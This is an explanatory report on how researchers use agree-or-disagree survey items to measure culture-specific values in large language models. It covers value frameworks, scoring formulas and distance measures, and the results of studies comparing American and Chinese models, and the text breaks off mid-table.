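# Do large language models hold culture-specific values? What agree-or-disagree questions can show

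## What value surveys measure, and what changes when the respondent is a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large collections of text to produce a plausible reply to the text a person gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and similar products run on such models, and people consult them in dozens of languages. To study what values these systems convey, researchers have borrowed a method from social science. They give a model a normative statement, which is a claim about what is good or what people ought to do, and record whether the reply expresses agreement.

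One such statement concerns the duty of adult children to look after a parent who is ill. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, put it in eight European languages to seven models from 2024, all now outdated. Human translators had prepared the wording for a large international survey. Of the 24 statements tested, this was one of the four on which the models' answers depended most on the language of the question. If a bilingual person's answer changed with the language, an interviewer would wonder whether that person lacked a settled view, adapted the answer to the listener, or understood the two versions of the question differently. The same doubts arise about a model, and most of the disputes in this field are about them.

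### Values, orientations and positions

Social scientists have no agreed definition of a value. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), most accounts share the ideas that values concern what people find important in life, guide how they act, and often come with strong feelings. A questionnaire records only what people say is important to them. Finding out whether it guides their conduct requires observing them.

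This report uses three further terms to describe the gap between what models say and what they do. A *stated position* is the answer a model gives when asked directly whether it agrees with a normative statement. A *value orientation* is a lasting tendency, across many questions, to favour one kind of good over another, such as group duty over personal choice. An *enacted value* is a value that shows in what a model decides, advises or writes when it isn't being asked about its values.

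A single answer is weak evidence of a value orientation. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, use the statement "Unpaid internships should be banned", taken from an online debate platform. They interpret agreement as a sign of egalitarian values and disagreement as a sign of accepting hierarchy. That is reasonable, but someone might also oppose the ban because they worry that beginners would find fewer places. The evidence is stronger when answers to many items (questions or statements in a questionnaire) on different subjects point to the same orientation.

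Studying the values a model enacts requires evidence other than survey answers. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, looks for values in ordinary conversations. It defines a value as a normative consideration that guides how a model settles on a response. Suppose a user complains that a job does not suit them. A suggestion to reshape the role puts weight on personal agency, while a suggestion to use the time to learn new skills puts weight on professional growth, even though neither reply makes a statement about values. The approach borrows from the economist Paul Samuelson's idea of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Huang and colleagues say that they describe patterns in responses and make no claim about what lies inside the model.

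### From individual answers to national values

In a values survey, interviewers put the same items to a representative sample of people in each country. People usually answer on a Likert scale, a set of ordered answers such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers average the answers by country, then look for items whose answers rise and fall together. They combine these items into a "dimension" and give each country a score on it.

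*LLMs and Cultural Values* describes cultural values as latent constructs that researchers infer from many individual observations. A country's score is inferred in this way, so it may not match the view of anyone there. For example, a country split evenly between strong agreement and strong disagreement has the same average as one where everybody is neutral.

*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) notes that most studies of culture in language models rely on existing surveys. A few frameworks recur across these studies.

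**Hofstede dimensions.** The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede initially based his scheme on questionnaires that IBM had given its employees. It now has six scales. Power distance is the degree to which people tolerate unequal power. Individualism contrasts personal pursuits with the good of the group. Uncertainty avoidance is the extent to which people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. A fourth scale, formerly called "masculinity versus femininity", contrasts achievement, wealth and fixed gender roles with quality of life and flexible gender roles. Long-term orientation is the readiness to give up quick results for later gains. Indulgence is the freedom to enjoy life, as opposed to restraint under strict norms.

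The psychologist Shalom Schwartz described a set of basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, that people everywhere recognise but rank differently. His Portrait Value Questionnaire avoids abstract words. Each item briefly describes a fictional person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. The European Social Survey, a long-running survey of about thirty countries, includes a 21-portrait version.

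The World Values Survey has run in seven waves since 1981 and covers family, religion, politics and morals. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave reached 66 countries and regions, and its organisers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15 percent of a country's population. The wave has 290 items, but their scales differ in length and some have no answers from some countries, so *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), a comparison of Chinese and American models, uses only 19 of them. Two studies that cite the World Values Survey may therefore share hardly any questions.

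The **Inglehart-Welzel map**, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condenses survey answers of this kind into two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. Each country is a point on the map, and a researcher who gives a model the same questions can plot it alongside the countries. The map is easy to understand, and plotting a model on it suggests that a model is the same sort of thing as a country.

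### Country as a stand-in for culture

Nearly all of this research uses countries to represent cultures. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn do too, though they concede that this is a "gross simplification". Languages do not follow national borders. English is an official language in India and Nigeria, so an English prompt points to no single population. People who share a language also disagree. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers from five regions to rate how culturally appropriate models' answers were. On the most contested prompts, some raters gave the lowest mark and others the highest, with coherent reasons on both sides.

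How much this matters depends on how much countries differ, which survey researchers still dispute. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) describes the two sides. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them. Akaliyski and colleagues argued in 2021 that nations are strong cultural units, with a larger effect than demographic differences within a country or religions that span several. The choice of survey items probably explains part of the disagreement. Wightman and colleagues compared Europeans' answers with those of ten models. For most of the models, country of residence mattered relatively less when the comparison used only Schwartz's abstract portraits and left out the concrete political and social questions.

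Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. If "obedience" suggests good manners in one country and submission in another, a difference in averages may reflect how people understand the word rather than what they value. Alemán and Woods, whom Wightman and colleagues cite, warned in 2016 that the value scales of the World Values Survey lack this property outside rich post-industrial democracies. Other researchers found that the short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey meets the requirement better. Human survey results are therefore an unreliable standard for some comparisons, especially those between distant countries, which researchers studying models most often want to make.

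Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, reject the survey approach. They define a culture as what a group regards as its own and what binds its members together, and they argue that it often cuts across class and education, which survey researchers use to group respondents. Their example is fado, which people in Portugal enjoy regardless of schooling. They prefer to test models with factual questions that anyone who grew up in the country could answer. This is a good objection to using the word "culture" on a chart of survey averages. It has less force against the narrower question of whether a model's opinions resemble those common in Portugal, because a model can correctly name every Portuguese king and still give an unusual answer about the duties of children. It is safer to describe national averages only as average opinions.

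### Where a model's answers come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of a text, adjusting its internal numbers after each error. The texts include sermons, statutes, newspaper columns and forum arguments, so the model learns which opinions tend to follow which questions. In the next phase, called post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and behave as the company wants, for example by rewarding replies that human raters prefer.

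Either phase of training could produce a stated position. Several studies found that models lean towards the values of English-speaking countries, especially the United States, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn consider it unclear whether the mass of English text or the tuning by American companies is responsible. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* that training data also differ between languages in volume, how writers frame an issue, the vocabulary of institutions and the supervision that follows.

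A model is not a sample of people. Wightman and colleagues used a European Social Survey wave with 50,116 respondents, but they put each question to each model 20 times and took the most common answer. Those 20 answers all come from a single system, so their spread shows how consistently the model answers, not how opinion divides in a population. Some researchers instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers with the shares of respondents who chose each one. Labat and colleagues note that this assumes the two kinds of distribution are comparable. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 60 percent, that does not mean 60 percent of any group of people agree.

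Another difference is that a person fills in a questionnaire in one sitting, remembers earlier answers and may try to stay consistent with them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues sent each of their 62 political statements to the models in a separate request with no memory of the others, so any consistent pattern in the answers had to come from the model or from the instructions they repeated each time. The best-known surveys are also very likely in the models' training data. Wightman and colleagues suspect that current models have memorised both the questions and the published results of the World Values Survey, which is one reason they used the European survey instead. That survey has been running since 2002, however, so the risk of memorisation may not be much lower.

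### Three readings of a stated position

On one reading, a model's stated position reveals a *stable orientation*, a settled leaning acquired in training. Labat and colleagues test part of this idea, the polyglot hypothesis that a model, like a person who speaks several languages, should give the same answer in each. But consistency alone does not prove an orientation, because a stock reply learned in post-training would be just as consistent as a conviction. In their tests, the most consistent answers concerned sex discrimination in hiring, same-sex parents and the environment, and Labat and colleagues suggest that developers' guidelines against harmful output could explain this. To count as an orientation, the leaning should also appear in the model's answers to related items and in what it does.

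On a second reading, the answer is a *perspective called up by the prompt*. The training text contains many points of view, and cues in the prompt select one. The cue may be the prompt language or a country persona, which is an instruction to answer as a person from a named country would. An article from the business school MIT Sloan reports that when researchers told a model to take the role of a Chinese person, its English answers shifted towards those it gave in Chinese. Altinisik and colleagues found that a single sentence of cultural instruction lifted Google's Gemini 3.1 above every Arabic-specialised model in their ratings. On this view, even the default answer, which a model gives when the prompt assigns it no identity, comes from some perspective that the prompt selected. The shifts should be orderly, but they need not match what people in the country think, because a model could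 consistently reproduce an outsider's stereotype.

The remaining possibility is that the answer is an *artefact of the question*, meaning that it depends on the wording, the order of the options or the conventions of replying. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) separates a model's judgments from its "answer habit", a systematic preference for answering in a certain way. The difference matters most with negative questions. An English speaker who answers "yes" to "Isn't that wrong?" normally means that it is wrong, while in some other languages "yes" can mean that it is not wrong. The study found that models' judgments largely agreed across question forms, but after a negative question the opening "yes" or "no" could contradict the sentence that followed. A researcher who recorded only that first word would report a change of values that had not occurred.

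The readings lead to different expectations about what happens when a researcher changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Stable orientation | Called-up perspective | Artefact of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording, answer order or layout | Answer holds | Answer holds within one language and persona | Answer moves |
| Prompt language | Answer holds | Related answers shift in the same direction | Answers shift without a pattern across related items |
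| Country persona | Model may play the part, but its default answer returns afterwards | Answers shift much as they do in that country's language | Any shift depends on how the instruction is phrased |
| Task: a decision or advice instead of a questionnaire | Conduct matches the stated position | Conduct matches when the same cues are present | No dependable match |

Real results are messier than the table, because one model can fit different readings on different items. Labat and colleagues found near-total agreement across languages on some questions and firm splits by language on others, mainly about work and family duty. Translation can also make an artefact look like a perspective. If the French version of an item is more strongly worded than the English, a model may answer differently in French every time, however the options are ordered. A second, independent translation can expose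 this. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tried that with Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, an online test of political views. The broad differences between languages survived, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts varied with the wording and the questionnaire. They conclude that such tests measure a model's position in a given language on a given instrument, not a political outlook that it carries from one language to the next.

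## How an agree-or-disagree probe is built and scored

Before researchers can report that a model agrees with banning unpaid internships, they have to choose the wording, the answer options, how to interpret the replies and how to turn them into a score. Two teams can give the same model the same statement and publish different results without either making a mistake, because they made different choices.

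### The statement

The main reason to take items from an existing survey is that thousands of people have already answered them. Researchers who write their own statements, or collect them from a debate website, run less risk that the model has memorised the questions, but they have no national averages to compare its answers with.

Survey items were written for people, and some make little sense for a machine. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* kept 144 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, after dropping those that call for personal experience or have a factual answer. Researchers who use Hofstede's current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM), can't drop questions this way because the scoring formulas use all 24 items, including "Are you a happy person?"

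Researchers also commonly reword the questions. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), which compares models with the United States and China, changed "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel" so that the models would answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also put the VSM items in the third person. The third-person wording changes what an item measures, because someone can believe that most people want a job their family respects without caring about that themselves. A reply about the average person is therefore closer to a prediction about other people than to a statement of the respondent's own view.

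Even a "neutral" prompt may assign the model an identity. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), the standard instruction tells the model that it is a human being, and several versions add "average" or "typical". The result is close to a default answer, but the model is still answering in a role.

### The answers on offer

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) opens with questions about an ideal job, answered on a scale from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). Its agree-or-disagree items run from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree"), with "undecided" in the middle. Low numbers therefore mean strong endorsement, which is easy to forget when reading the formulas.

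If a scale has a middle option, the researcher can't tell whether a model that chooses it has a balanced view or is avoiding the subject. Without a middle option, a model with no leaning has to pick a side. Khan and colleagues used a five-point scale for the VSM and a four-point scale with no middle option for 180 questions from international opinion polls. For comparing a model with people, the safest choice is to use the same options those people saw.

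Most prompts also try to prevent refusals. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told models to make only one choice and always include a number. Some models refuse anyway, and the researcher then has to decide how to score the refusal. Coding it as "undecided" would put a model that won't discuss abortion in the same group as people who are torn about it. Nguyen and Ahmad leave the score undefined, which is more honest, but they had to leave two of their twelve models off their map as a result.

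Probes also differ in whether the model may reason before it answers. Nguyen and Ahmad did not allow it, while Sukiennik and colleagues let models explain their answers but recorded only the number. When a model reasons before choosing, its answer depends partly on what it has just written, so the two procedures can measure different things.

### Reading the reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can therefore determine a model's answer in several ways, which *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, groups into three types.

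**Token probabilities.** The researcher labels the options A to D and records the probability that the model's reply begins with each letter. One request can give the probabilities of all the options. But some companies share only the probabilities of the most likely tokens (the top 20 in OpenAI's case), so the probability of an unlikely option may be missing.

In **restricted generation**, the model has to name one of the options in a fixed format, and the software can block every other output. In a variant, the model writes a percentage for each option, which researchers call a verbalized distribution. These percentages may not match how often the model would pick each option if asked a hundred times.

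In open generation, the model replies freely, and a second step, often another request to a model, sorts the reply into one of the options. This method is closest to ordinary use, but the sorting can introduce errors.

These readings can contradict one another. Suppose a model is about to reply "My answer is C". The first token is "My", which takes nearly all the probability. The little that remains for the letters A to D reflects only the unlikely case where the reply starts with a bare letter, and A may well be the most probable of them. *My Answer is C* (2024) documented this mismatch on American opinion-poll questions. *Look at the Text* (2024) shows how large it can be on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where the right answers are known. One version of Google's Gemma scored 30.2 percent when researchers read the first token and 50.8 percent when they read the text, while a Mistral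 model's two scores were almost equal. Both models are long outdated, but the mismatch comes from training models to answer in sentences, and current models have had plenty of that training.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods. It compares eight ways of reading a model's answer, using 32 million simulated answers to German and American political surveys from ten freely downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers also relabelled the options and reversed their order to see whether the models' choices changed. They scored agreement between versions on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when forced to name an option. Classifying free-text answers gave a similar score, 0.76, but took far more computing.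 Verbalized distributions came closest to matching the spread of opinion within groups of voters.

I would not apply that ranking to value probes without more evidence. The models in this test had to predict how a described person would answer, and a method that forecasts voters well may not elicit a model's own stated position well. The finding that token probabilities are fragile seems more likely to apply, since a result that changes when options A and D swap places is poor evidence of a model's view on internships.

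JEV, a recent kind of model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, avoids the parsing problem because it returns a probability for every option and never writes text. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, turn those probabilities into an expected answer by multiplying each option's number by its probability and adding the results. If JEV gives option 2 a probability of 60 percent and option 3 a probability of 40 percent, the expected answer is 2.4.

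### Repetition, temperature and order

A model may give different replies to the same question, depending on a setting called temperature. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token. At 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Higher settings bring the probabilities closer together, so an 80–20 split between two tokens becomes 67–33 at temperature 2.

Khan et al. and Sukiennik et al. set the temperature to 0 and averaged three runs. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it hides how close the decision was, because the model picks an option every time whether its probability is 51 or 99 percent. Luther and Brown wanted the variety of a real population, so they set the temperature to 2 and treated 20 completed questionnaires as 20 respondents, the minimum in the VSM manual. But how much variety they got depends on the temperature they chose.

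Repeating the same prompt doesn't fix this. Asseri and Asseri sent every prompt 30 times and got nearly identical answers, so they did not count the repetitions as independent observations. A thousand repetitions would give a tiny margin of error, but only for the answer to one wording.

To account for a model's preference for options in certain positions, researchers can run each item with the options in both orders, score the replies by meaning rather than position, and average the scores. But a model that always picks the first option will "strongly agree" in one version and "strongly disagree" in the other, so its average will look perfectly moderate. Researchers should therefore report the gap between the two versions along with the average.

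### From answers to a Hofstede score

The VSM assigns four items to each of its six dimensions. The formula for power distance, as Luther and Brown give it from the manual, is:

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

Each *m* is the average answer to the item with that number. Respondents rate how important it is to have a boss who consults them about decisions involving their work (item 07) and a boss they can respect (item 02). They also rate how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (item 20), from 1 for "never" to 5 for "always". Item 23 is the statement that an organisation should avoid giving people two bosses at all cost. On items 07 and 02, low numbers mean high importance, so someone who cares little about being consulted raises the score.

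In an invented example, a model answers 2 on items 07, 02 and 20, and 3 on item 23. The first bracket is zero and the second is minus one, so the score is −25 plus C. If the answer on consultation (item 07) changes from "very important" to "of moderate importance", the score rises by 35 points. The published scores for the United States and Saudi Arabia, 40 and 95, are 55 points apart. An average over hundreds of people can change by small fractions, but a model that gives one fixed answer can only change by whole steps, so one step on one item can look like most of the difference between two countries.

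The constant C is a bigger problem. Each researcher chooses it, and nobody has published the constants behind the country scores. If C is 65, the invented model's score exactly matches that of the United States, and if C is 120, it matches Saudi Arabia's. Khan and colleagues set all constants to zero. Luther and Brown chose theirs to fit the results between 0 and 100, or to centre them on 50 where they didn't fit, so adding another model could change the others' scores. Asseri and Asseri, following an argument by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, conclude that the data cannot determine the distance between a model's score and a country's published score.

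Researchers can remove the constant by having the same model answer once as a Saudi and once as an American, then subtracting one score from the other. When they compare this difference with the published one, they need to check both its direction and its accuracy, because movement in the right direction alone can make a model look much better than it is. Asseri and Asseri report that, in English, JEV moved 87 percent of the way along the published Saudi–American difference, but the difference it produced was still off by 62 percent of the published difference's size, largely because long-term orientation came out reversed.

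Hofstede objected to comparisons with his published table. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, he criticised two researchers who had compared Arab students with IBM employees surveyed around 1970 and were surprised that the scores differed. In his view, the questionnaire can only compare groups that are alike in everything except nationality. He wrote that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, but that nobody should expect them to reproduce the scores. There is no obvious group of people who would match a language model in age, sex and occupation.

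Whether the formulas work for people is also in doubt. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) gave the items for three of the dimensions to 22,863 people in 57 countries. Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether the items in a scale rise and fall together, should usually be at least 0.7. It was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance, whose items tended to move in opposite directions. The new country scores also correlated only weakly with the published ones, between 0.17 and 0.28. Most respondents were students, but Hofstede's method favours uniform samples, and the alphas were nearly as poor in a more uniform group of young women at college. A model's power distance score may therefore not describe any single attitude, even with the constant set aside.

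To get a single distance, studies have to combine the gaps on six dimensions. Luther and Brown add up the absolute sizes of the gaps. *CulFiT* (2025), which proposes a way of training models on cultural material, squares the gaps, adds them and takes the square root, so one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total. If one model is 60 points off on one dimension and another is 10 points off on all six, both have a distance of 60 by Luther and Brown's method, but their distances by *CulFiT*'s method are 60 and about 24. Small slips in the formulas also matter. *CulFiT* prints a weight of 25 in the masculinity formula, while the weight is 35 in both Luther and Brown and Asseri and Asseri.

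### Placing a model on the map

An advantage of the Inglehart-Welzel map is that it has no constant for each study to choose. Nguyen and Ahmad follow the procedure in Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The procedure uses ten survey measures: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, and two indices built from several questions, one on post-materialism and one on autonomy.

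They take the average answer of each country and rescale every measure so that the typical difference between countries equals one unit. Principal component analysis then looks for the weighted sum of the ten measures on which countries differ most. This is the first component, PC1. The second, PC2, is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining differences while being uncorrelated with PC1. Two last formulas line the results up with the published map:

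x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

The map's x-axis runs from survival to self-expression, and its y-axis from traditional to secular. To plot a model, the researcher applies the same rescaling and weights to its ten answers. All ten are required, so a model that refuses even one question can't be plotted.

The map's scale is based on national averages, which are much closer together than individual opinions. Suppose, with invented figures, that countries average 4 out of 10 on whether abortion is justifiable and typically differ from that by 1.5. A model that always answers 10 is then 6 points above the average country, or four times the typical difference. So is any person who answers 10, and every country has such people. Nguyen and Ahmad marked two small Qwen models at the top edge of their chart because the models' true positions lay beyond it. A model may land that far out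 only because it is a single respondent plotted on a chart made for averages, so its position doesn't necessarily mean that it holds values no person holds.

### Comparing whole distributions

The Hofstede formulas and the map both use averages. The alternative is to compare, for each item, the share of people who chose each option with the probability the model gives that option, and then average the results over items.

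A common measure for this is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the model's shares p and the country's shares q. For each option, take the midpoint m = (p + q)/2. Then calculate:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The sums run over all options, and an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Both are 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. Between those values the two can differ a lot, so readers need to know which one a paper reports.

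This measure ignores the order of the options. If no one has chosen "agree" or "strongly disagree", moving people from "strongly agree" to either one changes the measure by the same amount. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* therefore relies mainly on the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper divides this distance by the largest possible number of steps and subtracts the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

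### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A model and people from two countries respond to the statement "Unpaid internships should be banned" on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree").

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Country A | 50% | 15% | 20% | 15% | 2.0 |
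| Country B | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2.4 |

For the model and Country B, the midpoints are 7.5, 70, 17.5 and 5 percent. The model's sum comes to 0.207 and the country's to 0.132. Half of each gives a divergence of 0.169, and the square root is a distance of 0.41. The same steps for Country A give 0.69. Other measures give other verdicts:

| Measure | Gap to Country A | Gap to Country B | Closer country |
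|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.0 | 0.4 | A |
| Share on the "agree" side | 30 points | 35 points | A |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.69 | 0.41 | B |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.90 steps | 0.50 steps | B |

The model's average answer matches Country A's exactly, even though only 15 percent of people there gave the answer the model nearly always gives. Its distribution of answers is closer to Country B's, but the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two countries is 0.43, and the model is about that far from Country B, its "closest country". A ranking always puts some country first, whether or not the model resembles it, and a longer list of countries makes a fairly close match by chance more likely. This happened in Luther and Brown's results, where GPT-4, a model from 2023, was closer to China (128 points) than to the United States (192 points), but still over their limit of 120 points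 in total for even a "soft" alignment.

High scores can mislead in the same way. On the 0-to-1 Wasserstein scale, the invented model scores 0.83 for Country B, but a model with no opinion, spreading its answer evenly with 25 percent on each option, would score 0.87. A score therefore needs a baseline, and *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* uses the average distribution of people worldwide. Sukiennik and colleagues found a related problem with Hofstede scores. On raw distance, India looked like the best match for their models, all from 2024 or earlier, but this was because the models tended towards a global average and India lies near it. They correct for this by dividing a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from that country. India then gets 1.02 and the United States 1.99, which makes the United States the better match of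 the two.

If the model instead answers "agree" every time, its average is still 2.0, the same as Country A's, but its Jensen-Shannon distance from Country A rises to 0.82. A model that always gives the same answer, whichever it is, can't get closer than 0.56 to either country, because the most popular option in each is chosen by half the population. Raising the original model's temperature to 2 would change its shares to roughly 16, 68, 16 and 0 percent. That distribution is flatter, but most of the weight is still on "agree", and Country A's answers are spread differently.

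Whether this lack of disagreement is a fault depends on what the model is for. It is a serious defect if a company wants to replace an opinion poll with the model. But when someone asks the model for its view of unpaid internships, one steady answer is reasonable, since no single citizen of Country A matches the country's distribution either. In that case, it is more useful to compare the model's answer with the share of people who would give the same one, which is 15 percent in Country A and 50 percent in Country B.

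## Survey studies: whose answers models give by default

Most survey studies of language models compare a model's default answers with the average answers from different countries to see which they most resemble. The early studies tested only American models and found that their answers tended to resemble those of rich Western countries. Researchers have since added Chinese models, more countries and stricter baselines, and the results have become less consistent.

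### The GPT models of 2020 to 2024

The best-known result comes from models that are now outdated. Tao and colleagues put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and compared the answers with those of people in 107 countries and territories. They used the standard "average human being" prompt in English and, for every model except GPT-3, averaged the results over ten versions of it.

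GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at 0.20 map units, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands and GPT-4 to Australia. Tao and colleagues say the models resemble English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The resemblance doesn't quite extend to the United States, which isn't among the three nearest countries they list for any of these four models. Americans are more religious than Finns or Swedes, and religion strongly affects a country's position on the map's traditional-to-secular axis.

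All five models leaned towards self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. They showed no trend on the traditional-to-secular axis. GPT-3 was near the world average, GPT-3.5-turbo was much more secular, and GPT-4 was back near the average. Tao and colleagues suspect that the secular shift came from human feedback, which OpenAI added to training with GPT-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI has published too little for anyone to check. Small distances such as 0.20 need a margin of error, which Nguyen and Ahmad estimated when they repeated the exercise in 2026.

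### Newer models and stricter baselines

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, covers 66 countries and eight models, including GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared the answer distributions the models stated with national opinion on the 0-to-1 Wasserstein scale, where higher scores mean closer agreement. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States best (0.897), Chile almost as well (0.895), and Egypt worst (0.786). China was among the six countries it matched least.

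Chile's second place is odd, but the study's baseline, the average of all countries' answers, helps explain it. DeepSeek-R1's answers matched those of the United States about as closely as this average did. They matched some rich countries more closely than the average did, but most countries, including Chile, less closely. The model's high raw score for Chile therefore shows only that Chileans give fairly typical answers. The researchers suggest that the model captures an "average" cross-country view and is not very sensitive to differences between particular countries.

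On 75 questions that appeared in three waves of the World Values Survey, the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched those of people surveyed between 2017 and 2022 more closely than those of people surveyed in earlier waves. This test used only countries whose answers the models matched about as closely as the world average did.

Luther and Brown obtained these Hofstede results with English prompts that assigned no nationality:

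| Model | Distance from the United States | Distance from China | Individualism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 245.25 | 104.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 222.75 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 127.75 | 51.75 |

The United States and China are 236 points apart on the country scores that Luther and Brown used, so both DeepSeek models are farther from China than the United States is. The models' distances depend on constants that Luther and Brown chose. Comparing models with each other is safer because they share those constants. The two countries differ most on individualism, and both Chinese models scored higher on it than all four American models.

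The third-person wording of the questions is a larger problem, since a high score may only reflect what DeepSeek-V3 expects of people in general.

Another comparison on cultural dimensions, *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), found that five of eight models were closest to the United States and that the DeepSeek models were again the farthest from China. But DeepSeek-V3's distance from the United States was 97 points, compared with 68.5 in Luther and Brown's study. Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, was closest to Iran and nearly as close to India and France. Middling scores could explain all three matches, just as they brought Sukiennik and colleagues' models close to India.

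A model's values may not be close to those of any country. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on Schwartz's ten values. On their measure, the two least similar national groups are 0.484 apart. Most of the models are farther than that from even their closest country, and models from different makers tend to be close to one another. For such a model, being "closest to the United States" may mean little. Some people could still hold similar values, since an individual can be just as far from every national average.

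### Does the developer's country show?

If a model absorbs the outlook of the people who build it, Chinese and American models should differ in the way Chinese and American people do. Negru and colleagues report this difference. They derived 281 statements, each relevant to at least one Hofstede dimension, from 1,534 debates on the platform Kialo. Each statement has a label from −2 to +2 showing which end of a dimension agreement indicates. For example, agreeing that marijuana should be as easy to buy as alcohol counts +2 towards indulgence, and disagreeing counts −2.

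They gave the statements to two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. In the main comparison, each model set out arguments on both sides before answering in the language of its home country. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the two populations.

That comparison includes only statements on which the groups gave different answers. As an invented example, suppose two groups answer 100 statements about individualism, scoring +1 for each individualist answer and −1 for each other answer, and they disagree on ten. On those ten, the American group gives the individualist answer six times and the Chinese group four times, so their average scores are +0.2 and −0.2, a gap of 0.4. Averaged over all 100 statements, the gap is 0.04. Leaving out the statements they agree on makes the gap look ten times larger,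 but it does not change which group scores higher, so the match in direction still counts in favour of the claim.

Negru and colleagues then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and plotted them beside the national Hofstede scores. The conversion is linear, so it doesn't distort the models' results. But the two sets of scores come from different questions and formulas, so bars of equal height on the chart don't mean equal values.

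The labels are open to question too. GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models produced them, and the same four families then took the test. All four contributed to every label, so this doesn't obviously favour one country, but it does mean that the models helped determine how their own answers were interpreted. Agreeing that Britain should stay in the European Union if the only alternative is a hard Brexit is labelled as avoiding uncertainty, but it could just as well show a liking for European integration.

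Four people checked a sample of the labels. They accepted nearly 95 percent of the judgments about which dimension a statement concerned, but on three of the six dimensions their own scores differed by more than one point on average. Negru and colleagues say these annotators came from the United States and Europe. The Chinese versions of the statements came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked them.

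The paper also gives each model's average over all the relevant statements. The next table uses these averages, with each model answering in its home language, to compare the gap between the two countries' models with the gaps between models from the same country.

| Dimension | American average against Chinese average | GPT-4.1 against Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 against Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
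| Individualism | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Masculinity | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
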